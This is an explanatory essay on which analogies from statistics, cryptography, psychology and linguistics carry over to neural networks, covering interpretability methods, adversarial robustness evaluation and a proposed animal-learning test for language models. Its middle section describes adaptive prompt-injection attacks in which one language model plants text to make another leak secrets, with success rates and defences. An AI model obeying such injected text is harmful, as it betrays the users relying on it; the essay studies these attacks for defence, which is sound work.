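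Of the 81 units and directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. But the researchers had chosen candidates linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other parts of a model. The clearest counterweights already opposed the verdict in the normal model, whereas a dormant unit like C contributes nothing until an edit activates it.

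### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues tested whether the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already got right, and located each one by patching. They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and measured how well each edit worked.

The correlation between patching results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where editors usually make this kind of change, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Edits worked almost perfectly at every layer the researchers tried except the last, so success varied too little for the patching results to explain much. However, the researchers found much the same with other editing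 methods, measures, models and datasets.

Patching did help predict success in one version of the task, where the editor had to make the model give the true answer despite noise in the question. That task is very close to what patching measures. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better.

Changing a model's behavior by editing one part of the network is also weak evidence that the behavior is located there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined attention heads, which are parts of attention layers, that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. The best possible edits to those heads made answers much more truthful, but the best edits to 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well.

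### How reliable are the edits?

A good intervention should change the property it targets and leave others alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both. They used sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden, and tried to change whether BERT treated the subject, "boy", as singular or plural. Separate probes checked whether this had worked (completeness) and whether the number of the other noun, "keys", had stayed the same (selectivity). The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

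reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

These are the results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Swaps the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Swaps the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Swaps the value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
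| PGD | Swaps the value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable at every layer. AlterRep was best in the last three of BERT's twelve layers, and the nonlinear methods were best in the other nine. Elazar and colleagues also used INLP, but they erased between 22 and 738 directions, compared with 8 here. Canby and colleagues think removal does badly because it has no natural counterpart. A singular subject can become plural, but no English sentence has a countable subject that is neither. Their scores also depend on probes, so they have some of the problems that interventions were supposed to solve.

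*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama 3, a newer model with 8 billion weights. The paper's own method achieves perfect completeness and is more reliable than rival methods on nearly every set of sentences.

Results also vary with the sample, as statisticians would expect. Researchers often use interventions to find a circuit, the set of parts that together produce a behaviour. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, report that the circuit can change with a new sample of similar prompts. Their method reduces this variation, but rephrased prompts tend to activate different circuits, and better estimation cannot fix that. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) criticises researchers for seldom reporting the uncertainty in such results.

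*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses reported brain regions that responded to social emotions. The paper warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An untrained network is therefore a useful control for interventions as well as probes.

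### Claims that outrun their evidence

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the level of evidence behind each, to see how often researchers claim more than their methods can show. In 53.5 per cent of cases (uncertainty range 44 to 63 per cent), the wording could suggest a higher level of evidence than the researchers had. Most of these claims were one level too high, such as calling a set of parts "the circuit" when patching had shown only that changing those parts changes the output. Of all the claims, 12.4 per cent were two levels too high, such as saying that a model "encodes" a property because a probe could predict it.

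These figures are rough. A language model labelled the claims, and seven models that repeated the labelling agreed only moderately. People checked 43 of the claims and corrected 16 per cent of them, mostly for minor errors. Under a stricter rule for what counts as a gap, the share falls to 47 per cent. Many researchers also use "encodes" loosely, to mean that a probe can read the property. Joshi and colleagues stress that the figures concern wording and don't show that the findings are wrong.

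### Running the same case twice

The statisticians were right to be cautious. BERT did not depend on the phrase boundaries that probes found in its last layer, and a probe could learn random tags almost as well as real ones. But their caution gave no way to predict which correlations would fail, and the Othello network's internal representation of the board held up when tested. The ladder of evidence transferred best, because it shows which experiment each claim needs.

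Researchers can climb this ladder more easily with networks than with people. Nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so the trial could not distinguish a drug that helps 20 per cent from one that helps 50 per cent and harms 30. An experimenter can run a network twice on each sentence, changing only the chosen activity, and count how many answers get better or worse. Ahmad and colleagues rely on this when they treat a model's computation as a deterministic causal system. The experimenter can also set any unit to any value without needing consent or risking anyone's health.

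Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about the counterfactual level, because anyone who claims what would have happened must also state what stays fixed. Another difficulty is that experimenters edit numbers, while most claims are about concepts. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate the effect of obesity on health. People can lose weight through exercise, surgery or smoking, which have very different effects on health, so "the effect of losing weight" isn't a single quantity. Likewise, many different edits can change a probe's output for a subject from singular to plural, and they may not all have the same effect on the model's next word.

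## Should a defence be judged against an attacker who adapts?

An attacker who can send inputs to a network can run it repeatedly with small changes, just as an experimenter can. Military cryptographers faced patient opponents long before computers, and they learned to assume the worst about what an opponent knew.

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six principles for military ciphers in 1883. The second, according to *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), was that a system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret, and the third principle requires that key to be easy to change. If the enemy captures a cipher machine, the army can choose a new key instead of replacing every machine.

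In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon made it a mathematical assumption that the enemy knows the system being used. He expected the objection that codebreakers often don't know it, and gave two answers. The first was that uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key. For example, a cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, or 88 bits, and hiding which of three kinds of cipher is in use adds at most log2 3, or about 1.6 bits. The second was that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the enemy will probably find out eventually.

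If this holds for neural networks, a defence that works only because attackers don't know about it should fail against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it.

### Spam filters and threat models

Researchers applied the idea to machine learning well before deep learning became popular. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer gains points when a message gets through but loses points for each change made to disguise it. If a successful message is worth 10 points and each change loses 3, the spammer is willing to make three changes but not four. A designer who knows these values can work out which disguises to expect. In the paper's experiments, a filter that anticipated the spammer's best response could do much better than a standard one.

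Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew everything relevant about the other. They admitted that this was unlikely in practice, but thought that both sides could make rough guesses. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could find out. They found that an attacker could learn quite a lot about simple classifiers, because there were efficient ways to reverse-engineer them. This result supports Shannon's second answer more than it supports their objection to the assumption.

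Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks on learning systems in three ways. The attacker may influence the training data or only probe the finished system. The target may be one particular input or any input that works. The aim may be to get something harmful past the system, or to cause so many errors that its owner switches it off. They assumed that attackers know the learning algorithm, and called this standard security practice.

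Security researchers now state such assumptions in a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. For a malware detector, the attacker's goal might be to get a harmful file accepted. The attacker might know everything about the detector, including its weights, and be able to change the file in any way that keeps it working.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence without a threat model makes no testable claim. Its designers could dismiss any failure as outside its scope, and a critic could claim to defeat an image classifier by replacing the whole picture. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a few secrets, provided these are easy to replace and nobody can work them out by using the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input can qualify. A network's weights make a poor secret because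 replacing them may mean retraining the network.

### How many defences survived?

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers usually limit how much the attacker can change each pixel, so that the altered picture looks the same to a person. From about 2013, many researchers proposed defences, and some hoped to fix the flaws one by one.

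Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-evaluated nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The defences' designers had claimed, without proof, that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Under the threat models those designers had chosen, six failed completely and one failed partly. The other two defences trained the network on altered pictures. With the stronger of these, the network still classified 47 per cent of small pictures correctly under attack, whereas a standard network classifies about 95 per cent of unaltered ones correctly.

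By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attackers, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated 13 of these defences and found all 13 substantially weaker than their designers had reported. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they published the result for every one they chose. They cautioned that some of the underlying techniques might still have merit.

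The 2020 result is more instructive because these designers had accepted Kerckhoffs's assumption and still overestimated their defences. Showing that they had done so required no new technical tools. Many had reused attacks that had worked against earlier defences without adapting them properly, perhaps because it is hard to try seriously to break something one has just built.

The problem has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues studied twelve recent defences and found all of them vulnerable.

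### What a fixed test misses

Random testing is good at finding common failures but not rare ones. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so a failure that rare may still matter.

Testing a defence against a fixed list of known attacks is better than testing it on random inputs, but the list contains attacks designed for older defences. Success against the list is also a proxy for security, and designers can overoptimise for it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that a standard collection of attacks succeeded against this image defence 52 per cent of the time, while an attack designed for it succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time.

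Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker. They wrote 21 scenarios in which one language model does a job, such as sorting support tickets, and another attacks it by controlling some of the text it reads. The attacker could try up to 15 times and see how each attempt had gone, but the defending model started afresh every time. The table shows the percentage of contests the attacker won.

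| Defending model | Won on the first attempt | Won within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 16.8 |

Testing each model only once per scenario would have made two of them look perfectly safe. The attack success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so the last column isn't an upper limit either.

Some of the increase could be luck, since an attacker with a 1 per cent chance on each of 15 independent attempts would win 14 per cent of the time. To check this, Jain and colleagues compared attackers that could see their earlier attempts with attackers that couldn't, giving both 15 attempts. Over three scenarios, those that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. Learning from failure therefore mattered more than repetition, at least in those scenarios.

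The researchers also reused the text from 62 successful contests without changes. It worked in 67 per cent of trials against the model it came from, but in only 12 per cent against the other two. A fixed test built from attacks on one model could therefore make a different model look much safer than it is. The contests used invented secrets and gave the defending models no real tools, so the percentages don't estimate the risk in actual use.

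### Rules for testing a defence

Carlini and colleagues turned the lessons from failed defences into rules. Designers should state a threat model, assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and then try as hard as they can to defeat their own defence. Critics have to keep to the same threat model, so a large change to a picture doesn't refute a defence that is claimed to withstand only small ones.

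Several of the rules check the test itself. An attacker allowed to make larger changes should succeed at least as often, and one allowed to change a picture without limit should always succeed. If either doesn't happen, the test is too weak, and a low success rate is weak evidence about the defence. Designers should also report accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a defence that rejects everything is secure but useless, and publish their code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as evaluating them.

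The rules come with a warning against following them mechanically, because a worthless defence could satisfy every one. Researchers had already begun to apply a list of five warning signs from the 2018 study in this way. According to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, researchers came to accept a defence if it showed none of these signs, although the list misses some cases.

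Language models make the rules harder to apply. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. A defence that used the same judge to block answers would get a perfect score by definition. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results difficult to reproduce.

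### Proofs and permissions

Kerckhoffs's principle helps expose weak defences, but it doesn't show how to build a strong one. Two approaches fit the principle well because neither relies on keeping the defence secret from the attacker.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the network's answer. Suppose a toy classifier has three inputs with weights of 3, −1 and 2, and answers "horse" if the weighted total is above zero. For one picture the total is 1.2. If an attacker may change each input by at most 0.1, the total can change by at most this much:

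largest change = 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.6

The total stays at 0.6 or higher, so the answer is still "horse", however clever the attacker is. The guarantee for this picture holds for any limit below 0.2.

The same calculation is much harder for a deep network, and researchers usually have to design the network with the proof in mind. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues reported that the best methods could prove a small amount of robustness even for classifiers of large, varied photographs. The best defences without proofs seemed to withstand far larger changes, but nobody could be sure they did. The proofs also cover only particular pictures, so they are weaker than the guarantees in cryptography.

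Attacks on language models have no natural limit like a maximum change per pixel, because an attacker can write anything. The second approach therefore restricts what a deceived model can do. It is meant for prompt injection, in which an outsider puts instructions into text that the model reads, such as an email. If an assistant can read email and make payments, an ordinary program outside the model could refuse any payment to someone the user hadn't named, even when a malicious email has misled the model.

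*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this separation. An adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine configurations, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked used ordinary code to check the model's answers before they reached the user, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. However, the test involved protecting planted secrets, and a program can detect a known secret much more easily than harmful advice.

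Stronger defences use an outside program to control the model's actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing two of them, CaMeL and Progent, against attackers who know the program's rules. The paper leaves open whether they would withstand a strong attack of this kind. Even a perfect program would enforce only the rules people had written, and users may approve a harmful action when prompted for approval.

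### Is the standard too pessimistic?

Some security researchers think academics prepare for the wrong attacker. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes a slogan from Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, "Real attackers don't compute gradients", meaning that they don't use the mathematical methods common in research. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders normally can't see the weights of a network intrusion detector or send it test queries, and that simple methods are more practical. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks and finds that it is unclear who would want to carry out some of them.

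These are good reasons not to put a lot of resources into protecting an intrusion detector from an attack that nobody uses. Carlini and colleagues agree that if attacks are unlikely and errors do little harm, a defence may not be worth even a small loss of ordinary accuracy. But the argument is weaker for chatbots, which anyone can query. The attacker in Jain and colleagues' experiment needed only another language model and some time, with no access to the weights and no mathematics.

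Critics also object to the limit on pixel changes, because an attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter has little reason to keep the changes invisible. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a threat model for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of it. Carlini and colleagues concede that the pixel limit matches real threats poorly. They defend it as a minimum, since a network that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Rando and colleagues add that even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, which makes them pessimistic about harder ones. They are describing what attackers could do, which leaves open whether anyone will try.

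A worst-case standard, under which a defence counts as broken if any attack succeeds, can also hide real improvements. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defending models' instructions in six scenarios, telling them to prefer the original task when later text contradicted it. Attackers then won 70 of 270 contests, down from 110. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, their wins fell from 23 of 90 to none, but in one about protecting a password they stayed at 18 of 45. The attackers were adaptive, so a test against an adaptive attacker can measure how much a defence helps as well as whether it can be broken.

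The value of a partial gain depends on the threat model. Suppose a defence halves the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 2 to 1 per cent. A criminal who tries once on each of 10,000 users will succeed about 100 times instead of 200. But an attacker who can make 500 independent attempts on a single valuable target has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, with or without the defence.

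## What separates lasting analogies from misleading ones?

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. Kerckhoffs developed his principle for ciphers that an army might lose to the enemy, yet it carried over to chatbots, which have little in common with cipher machines. Brains resemble neural networks much more closely, but "networks are like brains" gives researchers very little to test. Two theories of analogy suggest better criteria.

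### Relations that depend on one another

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Gentner (1983) separated attributes, which describe one thing, from relations, which connect two or more. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but neither that nor their difference in size affects how good the analogy is.

Some relations carry over better than others. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planets, but people who compare an atom with the solar system conclude that the nucleus is heavier than the electrons, not that it is hotter. Gentner attributes this to a preference for relations that depend on one another, which she called systematicity. The planets revolve around the sun because it attracts them and is much heavier than they are, so changing the masses would change the orbits. The difference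 in temperature doesn't affect the orbits.

Gentner uses systematicity to explain how people interpret an analogy, and treats whether to accept the analogy as a separate question. Comparing the atom to the solar system shows why. The electrical force between a nucleus and an electron falls with the square of the distance, just as gravity does, so even the equations match. But according to the physics of the time, an orbiting electron should have radiated away its energy and fallen into the nucleus almost at once. Physicists had to replace the orbits with quantum theory.

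A closer match between two cases can even weaken an analogy's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Antarctica is more like the freezing Mars of today than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is weaker for Mars today, despite the closer match.

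Gentner also asked people to explain comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb". They gave the highest ratings to the comparisons where they had written the most about relations. A misleading analogy with many connected relations may therefore be unusually persuasive.

### A link that could hold in both places

The philosopher Paul Bartha requires an analogy to have an explicit link, in the source field, between the known similarities and the new property, and some reason to think that the same link could hold in the target field. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, his method also involves identifying the properties that are critical to the argument.

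His example is from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. With a perimeter of 20, a 5 by 5 square has an area of 25, while a 7 by 3 rectangle has 21 and a 9 by 1 rectangle has 9. By analogy, a cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area.

The link is a fact about numbers: if two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. A box with edges a, b and c has three different faces, with areas ab, bc and ca. Their sum is half the surface area, which is fixed, and their product is the square of the volume:

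ab × bc × ca = (abc)²

The conjecture holds because three numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal. A box differs from a rectangle in many ways, but none of them affects this step.

In the encyclopedia's opposite example, two relations match but have no link. "Has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules for swans as "has the same length as" does for lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that gives us no reason to expect lines of the same length to gather.

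The Clever Hans analogy passes Bartha's test because the horse and a neural network are both trained on whether the answer is right, regardless of which cue produced it. Hans got his reward for stopping at the right number, and a network's loss falls when its answer is right.

### Four analogies that misled

Statisticians had long expected a model with too many parameters to fit the noise in its data and do badly on new cases. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image networks with far more parameters than training pictures could memorise random labels perfectly, yet the same networks did well on new pictures when trained on the real labels. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues later found that error on new data can peak when a model has just enough parameters to fit its training set, then fall as models get larger.

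Programmers can usually trace a bug to particular lines of code and fix it, and some researchers hoped to remove adversarial examples in the same way, one flaw at a time. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a network entirely on pictures altered to fool another network, labelled with that network's wrong answers. The new network still recognised ordinary pictures far better than chance, so at least some of the supposed flaws were patterns that help networks recognise ordinary pictures.

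The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that a statistical model would assign "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" no higher probability than the same words in reverse, since neither had ever occurred. In 2000, Fernando Pereira found that a simple model trained on newspapers assigned the grammatical version about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. Language models have since learned to write grammatically from text, although they need far more words than a child hears.

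In a game of twenty questions, a person who has thought of an object will name the same one however often they are asked. Murray Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a chatbot may name a different object each time a user regenerates its final answer. All the objects fit its earlier replies, but the chatbot need not have settled on any of them.

### Testing four marks

The two theories of analogy suggest four features that a lasting analogy might have. One is shared mathematics, because an equation connects many relations at once. Another is that the analogy depends on few assumptions, because the target may violate any of them. If an analogy needs two independent assumptions and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding, both hold 81 per cent of the time. With ten such assumptions, all of them hold 35 per cent of the time.

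Researchers should also be able to check the analogy's assumptions in the network itself. Finally, the analogy might concern the pressures on a learner rather than its parts. These pressures come from the data, the reward or an opponent, and they don't depend on how the learner is built. Horses and image classifiers have no parts in common, but both can face the same pressure to use an easy cue.

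The table applies these marks to the nine cases and the four that misled.

| Borrowed intuition | Shared mathematics | Few assumptions | Checkable in the network | Pressures, not parts | Main exception or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better compression brings more ability | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Later training adds ability at the same loss |
| Similar words have similar neighbours | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | So do opposites |
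| Knowledge is spread across units | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Some units respond to one thing |
| Learning follows simple physical laws | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Error fell much more slowly than predicted |
| A proxy fails under pressure | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | It doesn't say when |
| Hard tasks need shaping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pretraining can replace it |
| Learners use accidental cues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Networks often learn the real features too |
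| A correlation may not be a cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Some correlations are causes |
| Attackers adapt to a defence | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Some systems have no such attacker |
| *Misled:* many weights mean overfitting | Yes | No | Yes | No | Larger networks often do better |
| *Misled:* flaws can be patched singly | No | No | Yes | No | Some flaws come from useful patterns |
| *Misled:* text can't teach grammar | Yes | No | Partly | No | Language models learned it |
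| *Misled:* a model has one set of beliefs | No | No | Yes | No | Answers can change on regeneration |

Shared mathematics is a poor sign that an analogy will last. Four of the nine lasting cases clearly have it, but so do two of the four that misled. The statisticians had good theorems about overfitting. In the case of grammar, E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can be sure of identifying the right language in some broad families from example sentences alone. But Gold required the learner to get the language exactly right, whatever order the sentences came in, while a language model only has to predict ordinary text well. The mathematics was sound in both cases, but its assumptions did not fit the networks.

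Checkable assumptions don't separate the two groups either, because seven of the nine lasting analogies and three of the four misleading ones have them. They only help researchers find out sooner whether an analogy holds. For example, researchers could test the software analogy, which is partly how they know it was misleading.

The other two marks better separate lasting analogies from misleading ones. Seven of the lasting cases depend on few assumptions and six concern pressures, while none of the misleading ones has either mark. Predicting overfitting by counting weights treats a network as a collection of parts, and ignores which of the many settings that fit the data gradient descent tends to find. The belief analogy likewise assumes that all of a model's answers draw on a single store. It is also rich in connected relations, since a person's beliefs affect what they say, expect and do,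 which may be why so many people find it natural.

The pattern has exceptions. The connectionists made a claim about parts that has lasted for forty years, though their reason was partly a pressure, since a network with more concepts than units has to share units among concepts. Animal training gets full marks only because its row covers shaping. Instinctive drift, which depends on an animal's evolutionary history, would have scored much lower.

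Two of the entries for physics are "partly" because its theory describes averages over many parts and because Hestness and colleagues could not fully check its assumptions about the data. The theory correctly predicted the shape of the learning curve but not its slope. This suggests marking individual claims rather than whole fields.

### Picked in hindsight

Some of the nine cases could have succeeded by luck. If researchers had tried 90 worthless analogies, each with a one in ten chance of seeming to fit, about nine would have survived.

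Nobody knows how many times researchers have tried to borrow ideas from other fields. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched for papers that had taken a useful idea from another topic. It started with citations between papers on different topics and used a language model to discard about 91 per cent of them. Most of the discarded citations were only for background, so this is not a failure rate. The paper also mentions a study of 17.9 million papers, in which those that added a few unusual combinations to conventional work were nearly twice as likely to be highly cited. But published papers leave out many of the failed attempts.

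Luck doesn't convincingly explain the best cases. The equivalence of prediction and compression is a theorem. When Lapuschkin and colleagues took a tag that appeared on many training photos of horses and pasted it onto a photo of a car, the classifier labeled the car a horse. That result is much less likely to occur by chance than a general resemblance to Clever Hans.

Hindsight is a more serious problem for the marks. It is easy to find few assumptions in an analogy that worked and many in one that failed. The hidden assumption behind counting weights, for example, became obvious only after large networks had broken the rule. It is easier to judge in advance whether a claim concerns pressures or parts. A fair test would score new analogies before anyone knew the results.

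### Are warnings too easy?

Four of the nine intuitions are warnings that proxies fail, learners use accidental cues, correlations mislead and attackers adapt. A warning that something may go wrong is still true when nothing goes wrong.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking how often a warning comes true compared with some alternative. When Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated 13 defences in 2020, none proved as strong as its designers had reported. Elazar and colleagues got a mixed result for the warning about correlations. Removing information about phrase boundaries didn't harm BERT's predictions, but removing information about parts of speech harmed them a lot. The warning about attackers is therefore a good default for image defences, while the one about correlations is a reason to run an experiment.

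A wrong warning also wastes effort, as when people build defences against attacks that nobody uses. A warning that applied to everything would be of little use, even if nobody could ever refute it.

### Does AI confirm the ideas it was built on?

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI took its main methods from psychology: reinforcement learning from behaviourism, and deep learning from the study of mental representation. If so, it is not surprising when networks behave as psychologists expected.

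Eponon and colleagues say that AI also inherited the weaknesses of these theories. They compare remedies such as written reasoning and human feedback to a rule in Ptolemy's astronomy. Mercury and Venus always appear near the sun, and Ptolemy could reproduce this only by adding a rule that tied their motions to the sun's. In Copernicus's system, this follows from their orbits being smaller than Earth's. They argue that these remedies can likewise make networks behave systematically, but nothing in the networks' basic design requires it.

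Their forecast that further engineering might not overcome this limitation looks doubtful. One of their examples is a set of mathematical models that failed to chain two school problems together, but newer models can chain far more. The comparison with Ptolemy still provides a useful test for borrowed intuitions. An intuition deserves more credit if the result follows from it directly than if somebody had to add a rule to produce it.

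Inherited ideas can also fail, so a shared history does not guarantee agreement. Schulz found no sign of the helplessness that the dog experiments might have suggested. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) tested another classic idea, psychologist Edward Tolman's finding that rats that had explored a maze without food learned the route quickly once food appeared. Language models that first explored without rewards did slightly better, after rewards were added, than models rewarded throughout. But one model with 7 billion weights did worse on some tests than before this training, whether or not it had explored first.

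### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton reviewed the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but then general methods that could use more computing power overtook those programs. On this view, ideas from linguistics and psychology are likely to become a hindrance.

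But Sutton was criticising what researchers build into a system, and most of the nine intuitions are useful without being built in. Developers can use Goodhart's law to decide when to stop training without teaching it to the model. Sutton's own field also borrowed from psychology, but it took the way animals learn rather than the things they learn.

Sutton's bitter lesson is a claim about a pressure. As computing gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it gain an advantage, whatever their components. Sutton also chose his examples after the results were known, so his argument has the same weakness as the other cases.

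The objection is strongest for shaping, because a designer who plans every intermediate reward builds knowledge of the task in by hand. The reason for shaping still holds, but large-scale pretraining has made much of that work unnecessary for language models.

### A procedure for the next analogy

Somebody who wants to borrow a new idea could proceed like this:

1. State the finding in its own field, including the exceptions.
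2. List the explanations for it and what each one requires.
3. Check which of these requirements the network meets.
4. Work out what the network's training rule predicts on its own.
5. Write down the predictions, then run a test that separates the explanations.
6. Publish the result, even if the idea fails.

The partial reinforcement extinction effect, a well-known result about animals, makes a good test case. Rats that got food only some of the times they pressed a lever keep pressing for longer after the food stops than rats that got food every time. No one appears to have tested whether a language model would show the same effect.

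The partial reinforcement extinction effect, in which behavior rewarded only intermittently persists longer after the rewards stop, has exceptions. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, call the effect robust and say it occurs even when both groups respond equally often before the rewards stop. But Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, report that some experiments find the opposite when the same subjects learn one task with constant rewards and another with intermittent ones. Cazares, in *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, found no effect in one strain of mice.

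*Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* (Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell, 2024) describes two older explanations of the effect and proposes a third. The first is that animals learn to carry on when frustrated, because a reward has sometimes followed frustration. The second is that they remember that the last attempt failed and have learned that the next may succeed. The third is that each unrewarded response builds up a separate tendency not to respond. When rewards stop, this tendency starts from zero and grows quickly in animals that were always rewarded, but it has already largely developed in those rewarded intermittently. In the experiment, pigeons showed the effect only for a signal that had let them peck without reward during training.

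Anselme and Güntürkün add an evolutionary reason. Peregrine falcons succeed in about 47 per cent of hunts and spotted hyenas in about 30 per cent, so an animal that gave up after a few failures would starve. This evolutionary pressure acted on the animals' ancestors but not on the network.

A network has no frustration in the animal sense, and one that learns only by changing its weights has no separate memory of its last attempt. But developers can supply such a memory by listing recent outcomes in the prompt. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports that Redish and colleagues built a simple reinforcement learning agent that tracked the time since its last reward, and that this agent showed the effect. After intermittent rewards, a run of failures looks much like what the agent saw in training, so it keeps responding.

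Animals keep trying longer after rewards stop if they were previously rewarded only some of the time, but without a memory, the usual formulas predict the opposite. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.3, constant rewards bring the expectation to 1, and rewards half the time bring it to about 0.5. Once rewards stop, each attempt multiplies the expectation by 0.7. It falls below 0.1 after seven attempts in the first case and five in the second, so the animal with constant rewards should persist longer.

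Many training methods for language models, including the one Schulz used, compare each answer's reward with the average for other answers in the same batch. If every reward drops to zero, no answer is better than any other and the model stops changing, so it would keep pressing forever under both schedules. The test therefore needs a small penalty for each press. Schulz's game subtracted 0.2 for choosing B first, to represent a dog's effort in pressing the panel.

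With a cost, the average change in the model's preference for pressing depends on p, the probability that it presses:

change ∝ −cost × p × (1 − p)

The model unlearns pressing about nine times as fast at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.99, because a model that nearly always presses rarely tries the better option of doing nothing. Constant rewards probably leave a model with a higher p, so it should again keep pressing longer. To remove this advantage, experimenters would have to stop training each copy at the same p.

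These are the predictions to write down beforehand:

| Version of the test | Which copy should persist longer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only, same number of attempts in training | The one with constant rewards | It starts out surer |
| Weights only, equally sure at the start | Neither, or only slightly | The rule depends on current probabilities |
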